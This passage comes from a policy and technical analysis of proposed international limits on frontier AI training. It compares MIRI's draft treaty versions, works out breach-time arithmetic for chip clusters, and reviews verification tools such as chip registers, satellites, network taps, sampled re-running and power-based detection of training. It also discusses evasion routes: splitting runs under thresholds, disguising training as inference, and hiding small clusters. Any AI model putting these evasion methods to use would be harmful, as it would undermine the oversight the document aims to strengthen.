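| Runs of 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | Approved after 30 days of silence, unless the agency extends its review | Need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors; no deadline |
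| Register of chips | Due 120 days after entry into force, then every 90 days | The same |
| Moving chips | 14 days' notice, so that inspectors can watch | 14 days' notice, and approval |
| Challenge inspection | Majority vote, then access within 24 hours | Consensus, then access within 24 hours |
| Emergency change to a threshold | Lapses after 30 days unless a council majority approves it | Lapses after 30 days unless the council approves it by consensus |
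| Withdrawal | 12 months' notice | The same |

### Approving a training run

In the website version, a government reports each run to a new International Superintelligence Agency before training starts. The report includes all the training code and an estimate of the run's size, and the agency's staff get supervised access to the data. If the agency does not respond within 30 days, the run may go ahead, but the agency can extend its review as often as it likes by giving notice that it needs more time. A government can appeal to the director or the council against an "excessive" delay, but the draft does not define the term. The 30-day rule therefore does little to protect developers from a long review.

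The review would usually take longer than the training. By MIRI's figures, 1,000 H100-equivalents need less than three hours to reach 10^22 FLOP and less than 12 days to reach 10^24. If every review took 30 days, a laboratory that wanted the results of one small run before designing the next could complete only about a dozen runs a year.

The paper removes the time limit. American and Chinese inspectors at the site must both approve the run in writing, and either can refuse or demand changes. They also check that the code uses only techniques on an approved list. Inspectors from either country could hold up the other's run indefinitely. The threat of retaliation would give each government a reason to use this power fairly, but either could also use it as leverage in an unrelated dispute.

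The draft reduces the delay in two ways. Reviewers approve a set of small changes in advance, so a developer can adjust the training without filing again. They can also exempt, or presume approval for, safe activities such as work on medical technology or self-driving cars.

The versions also differ in who learns about a run. In the website's version, the agency keeps reports confidential unless it finds a violation. In the paper's version, the technical body passes the reports to the United States and China so that each can check them against its own intelligence. That makes the reports a form of advance notice between rivals. Coe and Vaynman's theory predicts that the resulting exposure would deter states from agreeing.

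Neither version requires inspectors to add up successive runs on the same model. A developer could in principle train one model in a hundred steps, each just under 10^22 FLOP, without reporting any of them. Inspectors who monitor a declared cluster continuously would probably notice, but a simpler fix would be to apply the threshold to all the computation that has gone into a model, as with the split training runs discussed earlier.

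### Registering chips before they can break the limit

Each party has 120 days from entry into force to find every cluster of more than 16 H100-equivalents, bring it into a declared facility and submit a register. The register, a baseline declaration, lists the location, type and number of the chips, their serial numbers where available, and their network connections. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so hardly any private individuals would have to report chips. Large data centres could stay in place and privately owned, with added monitoring. Owners of smaller clusters might have to move their chips to a shared facility and use them remotely.

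Neither version sets a separate date for the training limit to take effect, so it would apply from entry into force, up to 120 days before the baseline declaration is due. The legal text therefore contains no verification period. Scher and colleagues partly make up for this in an appendix that sets a faster timetable for large clusters.

The appendix estimates how long each size of cluster would need to reach 10^24 FLOP. An H100 performs 990 trillion operations a second at 16-bit precision and about twice as many at 8-bit precision, which stores numbers less exactly but is good enough for much AI training. The paper assumes 8-bit training at half the rated speed, which brings the rate back to 990 trillion. For a cluster of N H100-equivalents, breach time is therefore:

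10^24 ÷ (N × 990 × 10^12) seconds

With 100,000 chips this gives 10,100 seconds, or 2.8 hours. A developer that trained at 16-bit precision and half the rated speed, as assumed earlier, would need twice as long:

10^24 ÷ (100,000 × 990 × 10^12 × 0.5) ≈ 20,200 seconds, or 5.6 hours

The table repeats both calculations for smaller clusters and compares the results with the date by which authorities should have found clusters of each size and begun monitoring them.

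| H100-equivalents | Days to 10^24 FLOP, 8-bit (the paper's figures) | Days to 10^24 FLOP, 16-bit | Registration |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 0.1 | 0.2 | Day 1 |
| 10,000 | 1.2 | 2.3 | Day 1 |
| 1,000 | 11.7 | 23.4 | Day 10 |
| 100 | 116.9 | 233.8 | Day 100 |
| 16 | 730.7 | 1,461 | Year 2 |

The 8-bit column is safer for planning. Both versions of the draft count every 8-bit operation in full, so a developer can reach the legal limit as quickly as that column shows.

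In the lower rows, the registration dates are close to the breach times. Authorities would register a cluster of 1,000 chips about two days before it could complete a forbidden run, and a cluster of 100 about 17 days before. The largest clusters do not fit this pattern, since a site with 100,000 H100-equivalents could exceed the limit within three hours of it taking effect. Any site with more than about 11,700 could do so within a day.

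Each registration date also covers a range of cluster sizes, and the table shows only the smallest in each. The Day 10 deadline applies to clusters of 1,000 to 10,000 chips. A cluster of 9,900 could break the limit in 1.2 days and complete eight forbidden runs by Day 10. A cluster of 990 would take about 12 days to break it but might remain unregistered until Day 100, and a cluster of 99 would take about four months but might not be found until the second year. For clusters just below the top of each range, the deadline is six to nine times the breach time.

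Scher and colleagues do expect authorities to act before these deadlines. Owners must report all covered clusters to their own government from the first day, and officials go to the major data centres at once to stop anyone removing chips. Scher and colleagues also assume considerable preparation before the agreement enters into force. Governments should already be monitoring the location of domestic clusters above 1,000 H100-equivalents, training staff, and preparing buildings for chips that have to move. Companies can install cameras and network speed limiters in advance, so that inspectors only have to check them.

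If all these preparations were made, the inspectors could be ready on time. But they are only expectations in an appendix, so a government could skip them without violating the agreement. Negotiators could make the most important ones binding by applying them provisionally from signature. For the largest data centres, monitoring has to be working when the limit takes effect, because even a one-day delay is too long.

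A breach on the first day might do little harm by itself, since between 50 and 100 models had already been trained with more than 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025. A run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP, about the size of the largest in 2025, would take 100,000 H100-equivalents 58 days at the speed used in the paper. Inspectors who arrived a week late would have missed a violation but could still stop a new run of that size. However, a state that connected a million chips could finish the same run in about six days.

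### Most chips, but few of the clusters

The appendix puts large clusters first because they can break the limit fastest, are easiest to find, and hold most AI chips. To show how fast registration could proceed, Scher and colleagues assume that cluster sizes follow a Pareto distribution, which economists often use to describe wealth. Under this assumption, there are many small clusters and a few enormous ones that hold a large part of the total. They fit the distribution to data that Pilz and colleagues published in 2025.

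Let m be the smallest cluster size counted, and let a describe how quickly clusters become rarer as they get larger. If a is greater than 1:

share of clusters larger than x = (m/x)^a

share of chips in those clusters = (m/x)^(a−1)

The following example uses m = 16 and an invented value of a = 1.1.

| Clusters larger than | Share of clusters | Share of chips |
|---|---|---|
| 10,000 H100-equivalents | 0.08% | 53% |
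| 1,000 | 1.1% | 66% |
| 100 | 13% | 83% |

On these numbers, inspectors would cover half the chips on Day 1 by reaching fewer than one cluster in a thousand. The paper's general result is that authorities register most of the chips quickly but take longer to register most of the clusters.

The shares depend heavily on a. If a were 1.3, clusters above 10,000 would hold only 14% of the chips. Researchers can also fit the curve only to known clusters, a serious limitation when the purpose is to find secret ones. And a Pareto distribution has no upper limit on cluster size, whereas electricity supply limits the size of real data centres.

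Scher and colleagues argue elsewhere in the paper that the danger depends on the absolute number of unmonitored chips, so registering a high share of chips does not ensure safety. They think smugglers have probably brought between 100,000 and 1 million H100s into China. Even 100,000 would be enough for 100 hidden clusters of 1,000 chips, each of which could exceed 10^24 FLOP in under 12 days. They think sites with 100,000 chips would be easy to find and sites with 10,000 probably would be too, but they are unsure about sites with 1,000 and expect those with fewer than 100 to be hard to find.

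The paper also mentions a slower option, in which parties declare clusters above 100,000 H100-equivalents in the first 10 days and those above 10,000 in the next 30. This might suit inspectors who are still building capacity. But the paper notes that it would also give states more time to hide chips, and a cluster of 100,000 could complete about 85 forbidden runs in the first 10 days.

### Inspections, emergency changes and withdrawal

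Once the council orders a challenge inspection, the suspected state has 24 hours to admit the inspectors. Until then, officials may watch the site and search people and vehicles that leave, although an operator could send a finished model out through a network cable. A response that takes at least a day cannot satisfy the warning condition for any cluster above about 11,700 H100-equivalents, however quickly the run is detected. This limit matters less if inspectors are permanently present at the large declared sites and challenge inspections are mainly for smaller, hidden ones. With a hidden cluster of 1,000 chips, the other side would have nearly 11 days to notice the run and get a decision from the council.

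Deciding to inspect may be the harder part. In *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, a majority of the 15-member council can order an inspection. The paper requires consensus on a council whose only initial members are the United States and China, so either country could veto an inspection of itself. The paper relies on each country's own intelligence services to supplement the inspections, but satellites and informants cannot replace access to a suspicious building. In both versions, the inspected country must also approve the members of the inspection team, and it does not have to accept more than 20 challenge inspections a year.

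A state can ask for an explanation instead. The other side has to acknowledge the request within 36 hours and answer within five days, half the time the Chemical Weapons Convention allows. Scher and colleagues say even five days might be too long, because a cluster of 2,500 H100-equivalents could finish a forbidden training run in that time.

The director-general can change the training thresholds, the definition of a covered cluster and the limits on AI research without notice if waiting would endanger security. This has a clear advantage over an announced change because laboratories would have no time to rush work through before it took effect. The change lapses after 30 days unless the council approves it, so under the paper's rules either the United States or China could restore the old threshold by withholding consent. Neither version has a rule for runs already under way when the threshold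 falls. A laboratory might therefore have to stop a lawful run partway through and learn a month later that it could have continued.

A state that wants to leave must give 12 months' notice, four times as long as under the Non-Proliferation Treaty. During that year it must hand over its covered chips and advanced chip-making equipment, or make them permanently unusable. Without this requirement, a state could keep 100,000 H100-equivalents and train a forbidden model within hours of leaving. But the draft sets no deadlines within the year, so a state could keep most of its chips until the last month. A schedule that started with the largest clusters would be safer.

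Scher and colleagues doubt that legal barriers would be enough and mention stronger ones. The United States and China could each install a switch that permanently disables the other's clusters, or place important data centres in third countries that could seize them. Under any version of the draft, a state that leaves remains subject to "protective actions" if it tries to build superintelligence. These range from sabotage to air strikes.

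### What laboratories could do before the limit

The draft contains no standstill. A model finished before entry into force stays legal to use, because MIRI wants people to keep the benefits of existing AI. Its owner may train it further, but each later run must stay below 10^23 FLOP. A cluster of 100,000 H100-equivalents can perform that much computation in 17 minutes, so a company would want to finish nearly all its training before the limit applied.

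A rush to finish training before the deadline is therefore likely, like the rush to test before the nuclear test limits. Although the low ceiling on later training makes a half-finished model less valuable, it increases the value of a finished one, because nobody could lawfully train a better model from scratch. Negotiators could weaken the incentive to rush by setting the cut-off on the day of the announcement, but such a rule would have the practical difficulties already described.

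### Notice before limits

MIRI's two versions also differ on whether to take smaller steps first. The website text advises against it, arguing that the danger is already clear and may not become much clearer in time. The paper has an appendix that sets out six stages as one possible path, not as a recommendation.

The stages begin with a joint declaration by the American and Chinese leaders. They would promise not to be the first to use AI-driven cyberattacks on critical infrastructure such as power grids and hospitals. Their governments would start tracking chips, exchange limited information and fund research on verification.

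In the second stage, senior AI and cybersecurity officials would get secure communication channels, and the two governments would notify each other before major training runs and deployments above agreed thresholds. Once a year they would exchange confidential reports on their most consequential AI systems, including the locations and capacities of the data centres. They would not disclose model parameters or algorithms.

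Officials negotiate limits only in the third stage, when they also test methods for checking how chips are being used. The full agreement follows in the fourth. The last two stages are for using the time gained to work on the remaining dangers of superintelligence and eventually to build it safely.

This order helps because, by the time the limit applies, each side has received several data-centre reports and many notices of training runs, which it can compare with its own intelligence. The baseline declaration would then update existing information. If a government had been rushing, its rival would already have seen part of the increase, at least for declared runs.

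The incident channel that Washington and Beijing agreed to set up in September 2026 would fit into the second stage, but it would not automatically lead to the notices and annual reports. The stages have no dates, so two governments could remain in the second for years while algorithms improved and chips spread to more places. Scher and colleagues warn that both trends would make an eventual limit harder to verify.

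### A pause that starts with a finding

*International Agreements on AI Safety* (Scholefield, Martin and Barten, 2025) proposes a "conditional" treaty that would pause a model's development when experts find the model too dangerous, rather than on a set date. National AI safety institutes, the government bodies that test advanced models, would set a computing threshold. They or other public bodies would test each model above that threshold at intervals during its development. If the institutes concluded that a model posed an unacceptable risk, the government responsible would have to make sure that the developer stopped.

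The treaty does not specify the threshold. Scholefield and colleagues found that earlier proposals ranged from 10^21 to 10^25 FLOP. At the speed in MIRI's table, 1,000 H100-equivalents would reach the lowest figure in 17 minutes and the highest in 117 days. A higher threshold would give inspectors more time but allow larger models without tests.

A pause of this kind starts without advance notice, so there is no time to prepare the monitoring after the finding. By the date testing begins, the institutes therefore need secure access to models, agreed tests and a way to confirm that a developer has stopped.

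Laboratories would have no fixed deadline to beat, which should reduce the rush but probably would not eliminate it. A company that expected its model to fail the next test could train as much as possible before then, or release the model early where the law allowed. The North Carolina landowners also faced a restriction with no date, and some still cut their trees sooner. Testing after a set amount of computation would help more than testing every few months, because a large cluster can do so much training in that time.

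The larger difficulty is reaching a reliable finding. Scholefield and colleagues acknowledge that nobody yet knows how to make AI tests valid, reliable and comprehensive, and that the British institute says its tests cannot certify a system as safe. Small changes in the wording of a test can alter the score. The researcher Luca Righetti, whom the paper cites, argues that a model that fails a test of dangerous abilities is probably safe in that respect, but a model that passes may still not be dangerous. Answering questions about biology, for example, is much easier than helping a novice make a weapon. Righetti suggests first deciding what evidence would convince policymakers, such as a controlled trial with non-experts, and then designing tests based on it.

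A different answer is to make developers prove safety. Scholefield and colleagues would let the institutes demand a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the risks stay below a set level. Missing or weak evidence would then be a reason to stop. But methods for making safety cases are also at an early stage, and a strict institute could reject every case it received.

States would also have to trust each other's institutes. An institute may get full access only to models developed in its own country, so a finding about an American model would depend on American officials, who might hesitate to halt a national champion. The treaty would need China, which had no single official institute when the proposal appeared, although five Chinese organisations together did similar work. Scholefield and colleagues suggest that an international body might carry out inspections to reduce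 suspicion. Inspections could confirm that a developer had stopped, but would not settle a disagreement over whether the model was dangerous.

The pause also covers only the model that failed. Competitors could continue with theirs. Governments that want to stop the whole field would need either a finding about a class of models or a fixed limit like MIRI's.

### Deciding how a limit ends

A start date is easier to agree on than an end date, because nobody knows what will make advanced AI safe. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) recommends that the limits last for a fixed period and that a new organisation start work when the period begins. When the period ends, the organisation would specify the conditions under which AI development can proceed safely. States could still withdraw in extraordinary circumstances.

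Governments would only have to agree at the start on the length of the period and the membership of the organisation. Its staff would then have the whole period to study the exit conditions, which governments would otherwise have to settle when they know least about the problem. A fixed date also gives outsiders something definite to check. Eisenhower's 1958 moratorium had a fixed term, but it continued past that term without meeting its conditions for renewal.

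A known date for relaxing the limits might also lead companies to stockpile chips so that they could start training immediately, and their rivals might then do the same. Scher and colleagues would let the council cap the number of AI chips made each year to prevent stockpiling by states that plan to leave, and the same cap could work here. Drafters would also have to decide whether the limits would lapse or continue if the organisation missed its date. In either case, members who preferred that outcome could get it by delaying.

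The limits in MIRI's draft are open-ended. Scher and colleagues suggest possible conditions for lifting them, such as a research field with a record of solving safety problems over many years, wide agreement that its methods work, and strong controls on misuse, but leave the details to world leaders. Under the paper's voting rules, either the United States or China could keep the limits in place indefinitely by refusing to change them. Under the website's rules, a majority of the council could raise the thresholds, though amending the treaty itself would need much broader consent.

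Critics say this leaves the halt without an exit plan. They argue that the restrictions on AI research make the problem worse, because safety researchers learn a lot from experiments on capable models, and a ban would slow the work that is supposed to end the halt. Some of them would instead keep training more powerful models under strict control and use them to speed up safety research.

Scher and colleagues reply that this might work but would be an irresponsible gamble, because early systems may be too weak to solve the problem and stronger ones are more dangerous to build. They accept that a halt of about five years might reduce the risk substantially, and want an agreement that could last longer if necessary. Their reply answers the objection to the halt's length better than the objection about exit, since it doesn't explain how leaders would know when to end the halt. Finke's organisation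 could fill that gap in MIRI's draft without changing the draft's limits.

### Objections to the numbers

Many existing models exceed the 10^24 FLOP limit. DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese model from early 2025, used about 4 × 10^24 FLOP in training. Critics consider both this limit and the 16-chip threshold too strict, because much larger runs have not caused a catastrophe. At the speed the paper assumes, a cluster of 16 H100s would need about 1,000 years to complete a run of 5 × 10^26 FLOP. If the threshold were 64 chips, an unmonitored cluster would still need about 250 years, and inspectors would not have to search for the smallest clusters, which are the hardest to find.

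Scher and colleagues answer that nobody knows what size of run is dangerous and that better algorithms will increase the capability gained from each FLOP. They cite an estimate that the computation needed to reach a given capability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, in less than six years a 10^24 FLOP run would achieve what takes 5 × 10^26 FLOP today. The time needed for the critics' 250-year project would also fall quickly as methods improved. The draft therefore restricts research as well as computation. A low limit provides some margin against better algorithms, but capabilities could keep improving under it if research continued freely.

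The same estimate matters for the length of notice. If governments announce a 10^24 FLOP limit a year before it applies, a training run at the limit will by then produce a model that would have needed 3 × 10^24 FLOP on the day of the announcement. Negotiators who want to hold capability to a particular level would have to set a lower limit at the start or revise it just before it takes effect. The threefold yearly gain is only an average, however. The paper also notes that the transformer, the design behind modern language models, gave a gain of about 7.2 times at once, so a fixed yearly correction could be badly wrong.

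Other critics think the draft is too lenient because it allows chips to remain, so a state that decided to defy the agreement could act quickly. If governments dismantled the chips and the factories that make them, a violator might need a decade or more to rebuild, which would give other states plenty of time to respond. Scher and colleagues agree that this would allow more time, but they think it would sacrifice too much, since existing AI systems are useful and they believe monitoring can prevent forbidden training. Their breach-time table shows how heavily the agreement relies on that monitoring. With 100,000 chips in place, its safety depends on inspectors who can act within hours.

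Scher and colleagues argue against waiting until the danger is more obvious and the inspectors are better prepared, because dangerous abilities may appear without warning and delay makes verification harder. Governments might build secret data centres in the meantime. Once a model that can cause great harm exists, governments would also have to control how people use it, which requires more intrusive monitoring than a limit on training. In August 2025, Scher and colleagues judged that existing systems did not obviously seem capable enough to advance superintelligence much through ordinary use. More than a year later, that judgement is harder to defend, and an agreement signed now would probably need checks on use from the beginning. Those checks would add to the preparation time, and the paper gives no estimate of how long they would take to develop.

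## Technical studies: what can be verified before limits apply

MIRI's draft relies on monitoring that can catch a violation within hours, but most of the tools for this are still in development. Inspectors could start counting chips and questioning staff almost immediately. Sealed cameras and network monitors that both sides trust would probably take months to prepare, and security features built into chips would take years. The methods that are ready soonest mostly show that chips exist and where they are, and methods that show what the chips are computing take longer to prepare.

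Three long surveys compare the methods. Scher and Thiergart (2024) reviewed them for MIRI in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development*. Baker, Kulp and colleagues (2025) interviewed 18 experts for *Verifying International Agreements on AI*, a working paper from RAND, an American research organisation. Harack, Trager and colleagues wrote *Verification for International AI Governance* for the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative. The surveys discuss much the same tools but differ on how soon those tools could be good enough.

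### Methods that inspectors could use at once

Governments can start with chip sales records, because a few companies control production. TSMC in Taiwan makes almost all the advanced processors, three firms make the special memory they need, and the Dutch company ASML is the only maker of the most advanced machines for printing circuits. *How to Catch a GPU* (Koopmanschap and Barten, 2026) reports that Epoch AI, a research group, traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million frontier AI chips to the companies that own them. Epoch AI attributed 1.1 million of the rest to China and 3.4 million to a mix of small companies and unknown owners.

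Koopmanschap and Barten expect that investigators could trace much of this remainder but would still be unable to account for about a million chips, possibly enough for ten sites the size of state A's. Sales records also list who owns the chips but not where they are. Epoch located the buildings housing only 15% of the chips, although it looked only for large buildings and could not force anyone to answer.

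Nvidia is starting to check chip locations itself. Its Fleet Intelligence software, which verifies a chip's identity and location, covers more than 100,000 data-centre chips, according to TechRadar's *Buying Nvidia GPUs overseas now comes with new strict guidelines attached*. That is about one in 200 of the chips Epoch counted. Nvidia will require specialised AI cloud companies outside the United States to install the software, and will inspect some deliveries on site. Because an American company runs the software to help enforce American export rules, Chinese officials would be unlikely to accept it as proof of what the United States holds.

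A baseline declaration supplies the chip locations missing from sales records. Inspectors can compare the number of chips declared with the number sold to estimate roughly how many are unaccounted for. Governments could track each new chip from the factory once an agreement began, so most of the missing chips would be older ones. Scher and Thiergart prefer tracking chips to searching for secret data centres because the chip supply chain is narrow and developers are getting better at training one model across several sites, which makes each site smaller and harder to find.

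Satellites can find undeclared sites, but only fairly large ones. A site with 10,000 H100-equivalents gives off about 10 megawatts of heat. The building may cover only 2,000 square metres, yet it needs cooling equipment that normally belongs to a much bigger one. In the United States, 43% of commercial buildings above 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower, compared with 3% of smaller ones. Koopmanschap and Barten explain how these clues disappear as sites shrink:

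| H100-equivalents | Power | What a satellite could see | Data centres worldwide with more power than this |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | 10 megawatts | Cooling towers or large water-cooled plant | 335 to 1,325 |
| 1,000 | 1 megawatt | Air-cooled units like those on hospitals and hotels | No direct estimate |
| 100 | 0.1 megawatts | A 12-metre container with ordinary air conditioning | 10,000 to 30,000 |

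In one test, an image classifier found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample and missed all four below that size. Koopmanschap and Barten admit that their 10,000-chip boundary rests on this single public study, and intelligence agencies may do better. But nobody had tried to hide the sites in the test. If a state conceals its sites, Koopmanschap and Barten cannot rule out hidden ones with between 10,000 and 100,000 H100-equivalents. The site that state A left out of its declaration in the earlier example had 10,000, which is the bottom of that range.

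Electricity records can narrow the search for data centres, which draw nearly the same power day and night. But smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines do too, and American officials have counted 137 large cryptocurrency mines in the United States. The records belong to utilities, so a rival state can rarely get them without the host's help. Even a clear match would show only that a building is full of computers, not what they are used for.

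Inspectors can visit declared sites as soon as they have a legal right to enter. Scher and Thiergart think visits could begin immediately, with teams counting chips and setting up security cameras so that nobody can remove chips unnoticed. A visit confirms what hardware is there that day, but unless inspectors can also examine the software, they learn little about what the chips do after the visit.

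Interviews and whistleblowers are the best quick source on that question, since staff know what they are training. Baker and colleagues consider these methods relatively simple and nearly ready, but are unsure how well the methods would work, because a violator could share the secret with only a few loyal people, some of whom may lie well. Interviews would probably work best alongside sales records and site visits, which give inspectors specific discrepancies to ask about.

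Inspectors can also verify immediately that a chip is switched off. Koopmanschap and Barten propose this as a last resort. If monitoring cannot show that a site is complying, the operator would cut the power and inspectors would check that it stays off. This requires no new technology, but the owner loses all lawful use of the hardware. The Institute for Progress (IFP), an American think tank, warns that without better tools, "pacing" AI development "could become a euphemism for pausing it". A short verification period therefore favours crude limits, and states that want to forbid some training and permit the rest need to allow more time.

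### Methods that would take months

Cameras can keep track of the chips between visits. Inspectors could install ordinary ones on the first day, but cameras that can withstand tampering by a state take longer, because each side has to examine the equipment and agree on what it may film. The IAEA already uses cameras and seals in nuclear plants, so the parties could adapt existing designs. Footage can show whether anyone has moved or rewired the chips, but not what the chips are computing.

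Engineers could also restrict the connections between groups of chips. Chips that train a large model together must exchange huge amounts of data, while chips that answer customers' queries mostly need to send text. Scher and Thiergart give the example of groups of 128 chips with fast connections inside each group and very slow ones to the outside. They think this would require physical access and only minor changes to existing technology, and that inspectors would not have to see any code.

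At 40% of rated speed, an isolated group of 128 H100s would need about 62 years to reach 10^26 FLOP, compared with 29 days for all of state A's chips together. For MIRI's limit of 10^24 FLOP, the restriction would lengthen breach time from about seven hours to 226 days. Because it would also prevent lawful training across many groups, it would suit sites that only run finished models. It would become less effective if developers learned to train with much less communication, which Scher and Thiergart name as one of the main difficulties for verification.

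A network tap, a device that copies the data passing through a cable, could reveal more. Baker and colleagues describe taps on the connections between chips, which would let analysts compare the data with the work the operator has declared. Both sides would have to inspect the taps before trusting them. Baker and colleagues list among the unsolved problems how to show from the captured data that a cluster ran only the declared work.

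*Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues, 2026) proposes tapping the cables between a data centre and the outside world. A device computes a hash, a short digital fingerprint, of every piece of data that enters or leaves. The other state receives only the hashes, and the operator keeps the data in case inspectors ask for it later. Optical splitters let the operator see exactly what the other side receives, so neither has to trust a processor that the other controls. The device also strips out details of the traffic that could carry hidden messages.

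This is supposed to make it infeasible to take the results of a secret training run out of the building through the monitored cables, though it would not prevent the run itself. It works only if inspectors have made sure that there are no other cables. Cankaya and colleagues intend it for sites with 100,000 chips or more, but it has not been built yet. They expect a demonstration device to cost about as much as employing a small team of engineers for a few months. Two governments would need longer than that to examine a finished design, manufacture it and install it at every large site.

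### Re-running a sample of the work

Re-running is the most direct way to check a declared computation. The inspectors repeat a small, random part of it and see whether they get the same result. The method combines several tools:

1. The operator declares each job: the model, code and data, and settings such as the numerical precision and the random seed, a number that fixes the model's random choices.
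2. While the job runs, network taps record hashes of the data going in and out. If the operator changes its stored data later, the hashes will no longer match.
3. Afterwards, inspectors choose some records at random. The operator cannot know in advance which ones.
4. The operator sends the data for those records to a secure computing facility that both sides trust, where technicians check it against the hashes.
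5. The facility repeats the computation. To check a model's answer, it gives the same model the same question. To check training, it starts from a saved copy of the model, repeats a short stretch and compares the result with the next saved copy.
6. The facility tells the inspectors only whether each sample passed, so they never see the model or the data.
7. The inspectors add up the computing time of all the declared jobs and compare it with what the site's chips could have done. The unexplained remainder has to be too small for a forbidden run.

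The comparison in step 5 is difficult because two runs of the same computation can give slightly different results when chips round numbers or order their sums differently. *DiFR* (2025) addresses this problem for inference, the use of a finished model. For each word or word fragment in an answer, the verifier scores how well it fits the declared model and settings, then combines the scores into a pass or fail. A fail may mean that the operator used a different model, a less precise copy of the declared one, or different settings. This method does not check training, but it can confirm that chips said to be answering queries were doing so.

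Inspectors need surprisingly few samples. If an operator has misreported a fraction p of its records and inspectors check k of them at random, the chance that they pick at least one false record is:

1 − (1 − p)^k

Cankaya and colleagues give the example of 3,200 checks, which would catch misreporting of 0.1% with 96% confidence, however much traffic the site handles.

State A's 100,000 H100-equivalents can perform about 1.26 × 10^27 FLOP a year at 40% of rated speed. A hidden run of 10^26 FLOP would take up about 8% of that, so 40 checks spread over the year would have a 96% chance of hitting part of it. A hidden run of 10^24 FLOP would take up about 0.08%, so the same chance would require about 4,000 checks. These figures assume that every record covers the same amount of computation and that a check always recognises a false record.

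Training slowly on a few chips would not help the operator avoid detection. It would produce fewer false records each day but over more days, so the chance of detection before training ended would stay about the same. Fast training is a greater problem, because the whole cluster could pass 10^24 FLOP in about seven hours, probably before the facility had finished checking its first sample.

The last step is also much easier with a high limit. Inspectors would have to account for all but about 8% of a year's computation under a limit of 10^26 FLOP, and all but 0.08% under a limit of 10^24 FLOP. Chips rarely run at full speed, and Baker and colleagues list as an open problem how to estimate the work a cluster should have done. An error of a few per cent might be acceptable under the higher limit, but it would make the accounting nearly useless under the lower one.

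Parts of the method are now in trials. Amodo, a hardware engineering firm, is building a pilot that combines network taps with DiFR on a rack of Nvidia H200s, a later version of the H100. Lucid Computing, a startup, has fitted monitoring equipment to racks of H100 servers, and a government-funded team is trying to defeat it. That team controls the test plan and publishes failures as well as successes. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* describes both projects but gives no results for either. A single rack is also far smaller than a data centre with 100,000 chips, and nobody has yet built the shared facility that two rival governments would need.

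### Recognising training from power use

Electrical measurements might show whether a chip is training a model without revealing which one. A chip running inference only calculates answers, while a chip training a model also works backwards from each answer to find how each parameter should change, and then updates the parameters. The update step uses relatively little power, so training produces a recognisable pattern in the current.

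Three studies from 2026 tested this. Rahman and Tajdari (2026), in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry*, used readings that chips report, such as power and temperature. This needs no extra hardware, but the operator controls the software that passes on the readings and could falsify them. Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, avoided this weakness by clamping their own probe around a chip's power cable. They recorded 17 language models and 25 other kinds of work, then tried four ways of disguising training as inference.

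Both studies used labelled examples to teach a program to recognise training. In *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, Kimpson (2026) instead gave the program examples of permitted work only, so that it would raise an alarm at anything unfamiliar. His monitor examined current in five-second stretches and raised an alarm when three of five consecutive stretches looked wrong. To test it, he hid episodes of training lasting from five seconds to four minutes among declared inference.

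| Study | Recordings | Ordinary work | Disguised training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rahman and Tajdari | More than 1,400, from nine types of chip | About 98% accuracy | 43% detected in the hardest case |
| Gargiulo and Kulp | 1,610 of five seconds each, from one H200 | 97% accuracy | At least 99% detected for three disguises; 48–88% for the fourth, or at least 98% with an extra rule |
| Kimpson | 23.4 hours, from one H200 | One false alarm in 8.8 hours | All 188 episodes detected, typically within 3 seconds |

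These are good results for such cheap equipment, but two of the studies used a single chip. Kimpson's model had 168 million parameters, whereas frontier models have hundreds of billions, and he did not test an operator who adjusts its methods to evade the detector. At his rate of one false alarm per chip every 8.8 hours, inspectors monitoring 100,000 chips would receive about 11,000 false alarms an hour. A large training run should set off alarms on many chips at once, so inspectors could ignore isolated ones, but nobody has tested this on a cluster.

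Even an imperfect detector can help by slowing cheating down. The disguises in Gargiulo and Kulp's study cut training speed by 28% to 69%. If large runs slowed by the same proportions, state A's 29-day run would take 40 to 94 days, giving state B more time to notice and respond.

Under Kimpson's approach, inspectors would use the verification period to record permitted work on the operator's own chips. If they leave out a permitted activity, the monitor may sound constant alarms when it occurs. In one test without recordings of idle chips, the alarm sounded for nearly all the time the chip was idle. A contaminated recording is worse, because the monitor can then miss training without any sign that something is wrong. Inspectors would therefore have to supervise the recordings closely, and perhaps repeat them when the operator changed its hardware or software.

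In 2024, before these experiments, Scher and Thiergart thought that identifying a chip's work from its power use would be difficult against a state but might be feasible if inspectors had temporary access to the code. The results fit that judgement, since the most reliable detector so far started with access to the operator's permitted work. *Timing and Memory Telemetry on GPUs for AI Governance* (Saleh K., 2026) proposes a test for chips whose software and hardware inspectors cannot trust, based on how quickly the chips respond and use their memory. The test can suggest how busy a chip is, which might complement the power measurements.

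### Methods that would take years

Chips could eventually record their own use in a way that their owners cannot falsify. Some already have relevant security features. Secure boot prevents a chip from starting unapproved software, and Nvidia's Confidential Computing protects data during processing and can confirm which code is running. With further development, such features could produce a signed record of each job for confidential checking. Baker and colleagues think this approach could ultimately leave the smallest margin of error.

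Chips could also prove their location. Servers in several countries would send a signal to a chip and time its signed reply. A signal cannot travel faster than light, so a quick reply shows that the chip is near that server. The proof depends on a secret key inside the chip, and anyone who extracted the key could make the chip appear to be somewhere else.

Existing chips may not withstand attacks by a state, which can keep them in its own laboratories and attack them for as long as it likes. It might also have altered them during design or manufacture. Cankaya and colleagues cite a review finding that no single method of checking a chip's design and production gives enough assurance against a highly capable opponent. Software updates cannot repair such flaws, so Baker and colleagues warn that insecure chips may need replacing. About 20 million frontier chips are in use, so replacement would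 take years even after a secure design was ready.

*Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) finds that several tools that international proposals depend on do not yet exist at the standard governments would need. These include meters built into chips, cryptographic proof that a training run obeyed the rules, and checks that fully protect the operator's secrets.

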